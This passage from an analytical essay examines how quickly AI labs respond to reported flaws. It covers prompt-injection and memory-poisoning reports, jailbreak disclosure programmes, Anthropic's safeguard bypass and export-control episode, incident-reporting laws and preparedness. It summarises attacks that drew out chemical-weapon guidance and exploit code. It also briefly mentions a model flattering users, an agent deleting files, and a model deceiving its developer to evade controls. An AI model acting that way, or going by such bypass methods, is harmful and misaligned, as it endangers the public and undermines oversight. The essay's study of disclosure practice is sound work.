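Response times also vary widely within a company. The security firm Tenable (2025) reported a flaw in Gemini to Google on 4 April 2025. Google classified it the next day, filed it with the responsible product team on 8 April and paid a reward on 10 April. It later rolled back the affected model. Google therefore took four days to triage the flaw and pass it on, steps at which a large company would be expected to be slow.

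Google's repairs took anywhere from weeks to many months, so a single report isn't enough to judge how quickly it responds. It fixed a flaw in Gemini CLI, a tool for programmers, 28 days after the security firm Tracebit reported it, according to SC Media. Another firm, Noma, reported a weakness in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025, and Noma and Google had resolved it by November, SC Media reports. By then, the hidden-text weakness had been open for well over a year.

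Amazon's repair times look steadier. In 2026 the company patched another flaw in the same assistant 22 days after the security firm Wiz reported it, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*. That is within the range of its 2025 repair times.

The labs that grew fastest have mixed records as well. Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (slides, December 2025) shows that Anthropic closed another of Rehberger's reports as merely informative because a disclaimer already warned users of the risk. OpenAI was slow even when it was small. It had fewer than a thousand employees in April 2023, when Rehberger first told it about the root cause of the data leak in the table. According to the timeline in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI released a partial fix that December, for the web version only.

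In May 2024, OpenAI closed a related report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security issue. Rehberger submitted a second report in June demonstrating the harm, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September. The "model safety" label seems to have delayed the fix by a month and made the second report necessary, much as the label "research finding" later reduced the urgency of the German wiki incident.

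Windsurf, a start-up that makes a code editor, has the worst record of answering outside reports. The security firm HiddenLayer (2025) wrote to it on 1 August 2025, followed up on 14 August and published its findings on 17 October without receiving a reply. OX Security contacted both Windsurf and Cursor on 12 October about outdated components in their editors. Cursor replied that the problem was out of scope, and Windsurf did not reply. But Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive in July, and Cognition had agreed to buy the company days later. This upheaval may explain the silence better than size does. The acquisition also means that the two least responsive start-ups were by then one company, although Cognition had been ignoring Rehberger's questions for some time before the deal.

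Tenable reported similar flaws to Windsurf and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot. Tenable (2025) suggested a solution to Windsurf in September, then asked for news on 2 October and again on 9 October, four days before it planned to publish. Microsoft kept replying but said the behaviour was by design. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft asked for a draft of the publication, learned two weeks later that Tenable could still reproduce the problem, and passed the data to its engineers. Microsoft, the larger company, was much more responsive, but neither timeline includes a fix.

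### Jailbreaks and confidentiality agreements

Companies are much less willing to hear about jailbreaks than about conventional security flaws. Of the 11 policies in Piao and colleagues' collection that mention jailbreaks, only three accept reports of them.

At the frontier labs, the largest companies are among the least open. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first gain admission to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. (Anthropic also has a more open programme for jailbreaks related to hacking.)

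The two labs that accept these reports are much smaller than Google or Meta, but not all small labs are open to outside reports. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, compared seven developers' rewards for reporting model flaws. It listed none at xAI, DeepSeek or the Chinese lab Zhipu. All three were far smaller than Google, as was Anthropic, the only one of the seven that rewarded people for reporting jailbreaks.

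In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the fault without telling him, but neither he nor the public had any way to know.

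Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could later help somebody prove negligence. They have no evidence that this was xAI's reason, and having too few people to handle the inbox would produce the same result.

Google says it does not use a disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user could give an answer a thumbs-down or file a legal complaint. Neither option let them describe the method behind a jailbreak, and neither came with a promise of action. They also dispute Google's reason, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples.

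Both sides may be right, because they seem to have different remedies in mind. Training a model to resist every jailbreak could take years, while a filter that blocks a known class could be ready much sooner. A lab needs reports to build that filter, so the difficulty of a full fix is a poor reason to refuse them. Piao and colleagues quote another of Google's reasons, that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". That is a sensible test for stolen data but not for weapons, which harm people who never used the model.

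Because of the confidentiality agreements, outsiders can't compare how fast OpenAI and Anthropic fix reported problems, or check whether either has slowed down as it has grown. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and OpenAI's cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a third company's model may not be free to warn that company.

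Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is reasonable. They would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected labs. Each lab currently grades the severity of reports itself, often by unpublished criteria, and has a reputational interest in grading them low.

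Personal contacts help researchers get a report to the right team. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the labs before release. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that labs contest the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. The two have often had to write to people they knew on the right team, which most researchers can't do. A researcher without such contacts may find a big company harder to reach, but the unanswered emails to xAI and Windsurf suggest that smaller ones can be just as hard to reach.

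### A shared clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports for all the labs. It would check who submitted them, grade them by one published standard and notify every affected lab and the relevant governments at the same time. After an agreed period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish, and it would pay the researcher a reward from a fund financed by the labs. They model it on CERT, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

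Small labs would probably gain most from a clearing house. A lab of 300 people could receive graded reports without employing its own chemical weapons specialists or staffing an inbox around the clock. Pooling the work should also shorten queues, as a shared team does within a lab. The labs would still have to build, test and release fixes themselves, so a clearing house would not reduce delays at those stages. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

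The organization would publish how often jailbreaks occurred, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to fix them. No such figures currently exist for frontier labs. Such data would allow a much better comparison of large and small labs than a few researchers' timelines, because it would include faults that never reached the press.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released a first version of the reporting system, FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's process. It depends on labs choosing to take part. With ordinary software, a coordinator can eventually publish a flaw that a vendor ignores, and publication sped up patching far more than company size did. A coordinator could hardly publish a working jailbreak that gets a model to help make a chemical weapon, so a lab that ignored the coordinator's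 messages would have less to fear.

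## What besides size determines how fast a lab responds?

Researchers can't safely publish a dangerous jailbreak to make a lab act, but a government can apply pressure in other ways. The American government pressured Anthropic in June 2026. Afterwards, Anthropic let anyone report one kind of jailbreak but kept reports of another kind under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic runs both programmes, so its size can't explain the difference.

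### Two reporting programmes at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. After officials heard about this, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

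Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. All the other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Yet Anthropic fixed this fault in under three weeks, while it left customers to deal with the hidden-text weakness that Rehberger reported. The loss of its newest product probably influenced the timetable more than the severity of the fault did.

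Anthropic also launched a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other labs whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks kept its restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the two programmes differ because of the strength of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk.

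The timing supports them, but Anthropic was already becoming more open about cybersecurity. In May, it dropped a confidentiality agreement that had stopped its Glasswing partners from sharing the flaws Mythos found, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Its rules for ordinary software flaws, published that month, already let researchers publish at an agreed time and report similar flaws to other companies. The cyber jailbreak programme has much the same terms. The May rules also gave an email address for reporting jailbreaks of any kind, so researchers could report them before the suspension.

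The two kinds of information also differ in whether sharing them helps defenders. A company can patch a software flaw once it learns of it, but no patch can protect people from a recipe for nerve gas. OpenAI also makes researchers apply to its biological jailbreak programme, although it has doubled the top reward to $50,000. Two labs under different pressures chose the same restriction, which suggests that the subject is part of the reason. But danger alone doesn't explain why Anthropic forbids researchers to discuss jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its earlier invitation-only programme, run with HackerOne, also covered weapons and cybersecurity on the same terms.

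Anthropic's explanation is staffing. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the weapons programme is invitation-only so that the company can give timely feedback. This explanation was plausible for a company of about a thousand people, since checking a claimed weapons jailbreak takes a specialist. It was less convincing in 2026, when Anthropic had several times as many employees and was setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. The suspension probably explains why Anthropic opened the cyber programme when it did, and the habits of the security profession explain much of its form.

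Another gap at Anthropic lasted far longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, so outsiders presumably could not press for a repair while the gap existed. The comparison between eleven months and 19 days is rough, because if nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap, the longer time reflects slow detection rather than slow repair.

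### Legal deadlines and who has to meet them

Legal pressure on labs usually comes from rules that require them to report serious incidents, rather than from export controls. These rules vary with the size of the lab. The table shows them as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who must report | Deadline | Added above $500 million in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A published safety framework; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
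| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Nothing |

The details of California's law come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and those of New York's law come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the European deadlines. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

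The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. An analysis for the California Assembly counted the 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law counts them from discovery, so a lab can't be late in reporting an incident it never discovers because it doesn't search its old records. New York's 72 hours can start before a formal finding, once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. It's unclear whether a company counts as having learned something when one team knows it but the managers don't, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

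The revenue threshold is a poor measure of headcount. A lab that earned as much per employee as Anthropic would pass $500 million with about 76 people. The law also counts affiliated companies' revenue, so a 50-person team inside Alphabet would qualify as large.

These rules can distort a comparison between large and small labs. In California, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has the same 15-day reporting deadline, but faces no civil penalty under the law for missing it. Suppose ten labs would each take 40 days to disclose an incident without the threat of a penalty, and 15 days with it. If five of them earn more than $500 million, those five will disclose 25 days sooner than the rest, even if size itself has no effect.

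The threat may not be that strong for the largest developers. $1 million was about 13 minutes of revenue for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, while it is about 17 hours of revenue for a developer that has just passed the threshold.

Large developers in California must also give employees who handle the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and generally share such reports with its directors every quarter. This could help counter structural secrecy, since a warning could bypass middle managers. But monthly updates are slow compared with most of the public incidents, which unfolded over days.

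### Duties to report and duties to fix

None of these deadlines requires a lab to fix anything by a particular date. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The European code comes a little closer by requiring signatories to describe the root cause and their corrective actions, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. A lab could still take a year to fix a problem and comply, as long as it filed these reports on time.

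California's law could also punish slow repairs indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a framework promised to fix critical faults within ten days and the developer took twenty, the state could seek a penalty. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to leave such promises out of the framework.

The same law might slow some repairs at large labs. A developer must publish a report on a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model before or when releasing it, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Editing a system prompt would hardly count as a substantial modification, but retraining might. A large lab could then disclose a fault sooner than a small one but release the corrected model later.

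China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute. However, "promptly" sets no specific deadline, and content can be unlawful in China without being unsafe.

Few incidents at frontier labs would trigger a legal deadline. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria for escalating incidents on ten cases and compared them with existing laws. It found that both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have happened already. California's definition of a critical incident covers deaths, injuries, and disasters that seriously hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The only kind that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls,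 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California's law also has no provision for adding up small harms. At the peak of the Grok image scandal, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, but each image might count as only a modest harm. European financial companies, by contrast, have to combine related computer failures that have the same cause. California's reporting duty would probably not have covered Grok's images, the files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted or GPT-4o's flattery, and two of the three cases began before the law took effect. The law therefore explains little of the variation in how fast labs have responded so far.

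### Someone in charge, and permission to stop

A lab can also prepare before anyone puts pressure on it. A common way is to name an incident commander, one person who directs the whole response, whatever their usual rank. American firefighters developed the role in the 1970s, after agencies had struggled to work together on large fires in California. The commander of a small fire does every job, then hands over planning, supplies and communications as the fire grows, so the system works with a handful of people or with thousands. Many software companies have copied it.

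In answers to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It also said it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this within the past year, and had held at least one live emergency drill. OpenAI reported response leads, on-call rotas and thresholds for escalating a problem. It said it could roll back models rapidly but didn't specify how many hours that would take. Its rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

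The smaller lab, Z.ai, which had fewer than a thousand employees in 2025, described the more specific preparations. But both labs' answers are self-reported, and a rollback is easier to complete in a test than when 500 million people are using the product. A plan can also fail. OpenAI described its rotas and thresholds within a year of the GPT-4o rollback, yet in June 2026 its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring before it missed Grok's antisemitic posts overnight.

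Permission to stop work should make more difference when the evidence is uncertain. If p is the chance that an alert is real, H is the harm that each hour's pause would prevent if it is, and C is the hourly cost of pausing, then a pause is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose a pause costs $10,000 an hour and a real attack does $1 million of damage an hour. The lab should pause even if the alert has only a 1 percent chance of being real. An employee on duty may want much more certainty than that, because everyone will see the cost of a false alarm, but people may never learn what a justified pause prevented. A rule that allows or requires early stops removes much of the employee's personal risk in deciding to pause. The break-even point need not change with size. If a lab has ten times as many users, and both the cost of a pause and the harm from an attack are ten times as large, it should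 still pause at 1 percent.

Toyota has used a similar rule in its factories for decades. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve it before that step is due to end. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule follows the same logic, since work stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false. On aircraft carriers, any sailor on deck can halt flights. Toyota and aircraft carriers are both enormous, so large organizations can evidently delegate this power. These examples don't show how much time the rule saves, because they include no comparable organization without it.

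Anthropic's proposed system for handling jailbreaks starts with triage. Anthropic has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. An agreed scale could shorten arguments about what is urgent, but the days spent confirming the severity would still add to the delay. Anthropic has some reason to be more cautious here than OpenAI is with its tests, since pausing a released model interrupts customers' work.

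Labs' published safety policies show no clear link between size and willingness to stop developing a model. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, eight set conditions for halting development. Four of the five companies with the most employees have such conditions (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but not Amazon), as do four of the other seven, including Magic, a small coding start-up. If size had no influence, at least four of the five largest would have them about 42 percent of the time. These conditions also bind the company as a whole, and an engineer on night duty may still have no authority to act on them.

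### Can a small lab afford to be prepared?

Some kinds of preparation depend on a lab's size, since a small lab may have nobody to put on a permanent response team, but other kinds do not.

A lab can name a commander without hiring anyone, and a rehearsal takes little staff time. If 30 people at a 300-person lab spend a full day rehearsing, they use less than 0.05 percent of the roughly 69,000 days that its staff work in a year. A round-the-clock roster takes more staff time, but Z.ai's answer suggests that a lab with hundreds of employees can run one. Once the roster is full, employing thousands more people in sales or product design won't improve it.

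Size matters more when a lab suddenly needs many specialists. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving people from other teams. A small lab would struggle to do that.

Comparing labs of different sizes by the share of staff who work on safety can mislead. Suppose a lab of 300 people has 10 percent of them in safety work and 10 million users, while a lab of 5,000 has 2 percent and 500 million users. The large lab has 100 safety staff against the small lab's 30, so it can cover more specialisms and keep more people on call. But it has 5 million users per safety employee, against about 330,000 at the small lab, so its queue of reports may be much longer. Labs may also count different jobs as safety work. One could include the engineers who build filters, and another only the researchers who study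 future risks.

Outside grades for risk assessment don't simply rise with headcount either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all scored C+ in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, while Meta scored D+ and SpaceXAI D−. Google and Meta are both very large, but Google DeepMind got the same grade as two much smaller companies and Meta got a lower one. The grade covers how well a lab looks for dangers, so it is only indirect evidence of how fast the lab fixes them.

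### Separating size from its companions

If large labs are more likely to have good arrangements, a researcher has to decide whether to count those arrangements as part of the effect of size. The choice can change the answer. Suppose that being large adds two days of consultation to every fix, and that a round-the-clock roster saves three days. Ninety percent of large labs have a roster, but only 30 percent of small ones do. On average, the large labs are slower by

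2 − 3 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.2 days

Comparing all the labs would show almost no effect of size, while comparing only those with rosters would show the large ones to be two days slower. Both results would be correct. The first describes what tends to happen as labs grow and add rosters. The second is more useful to a lab that already has a roster, because further growth would bring it only the extra consultation.

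For other differences between large and small labs, a researcher should instead remove their influence before estimating the effect of headcount. For example, a legal penalty that starts at $500 million in revenue may speed up disclosure, but hiring more people doesn't cause the penalty. Press attention is harder to classify because a lab may attract it by having many users, which often goes with size, or by releasing an unusually capable model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

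There are too few labs to answer this question statistically. A researcher might want to account for headcount, revenue, users, number of products, legal duties, press attention and preparation. With twelve labs, a standard regression on those seven factors would leave only four degrees of freedom, so one unusual lab could change the result. Several of the factors also rise together, so their effects would be hard to separate.

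Comparisons within one company, such as between Anthropic's two reporting programmes or between Google's browser and its phones, avoid much of this trouble. But because they hold size fixed, they can show that other factors matter but can't measure how much size does. To measure the effect of size, a researcher would have to follow the same labs as they grew and record when each one set up a roster, came under a new law or lost access to a product. Anthropic has grown fast enough to be a good case, but it would have to publish the dates on which it received reports and released fixes.
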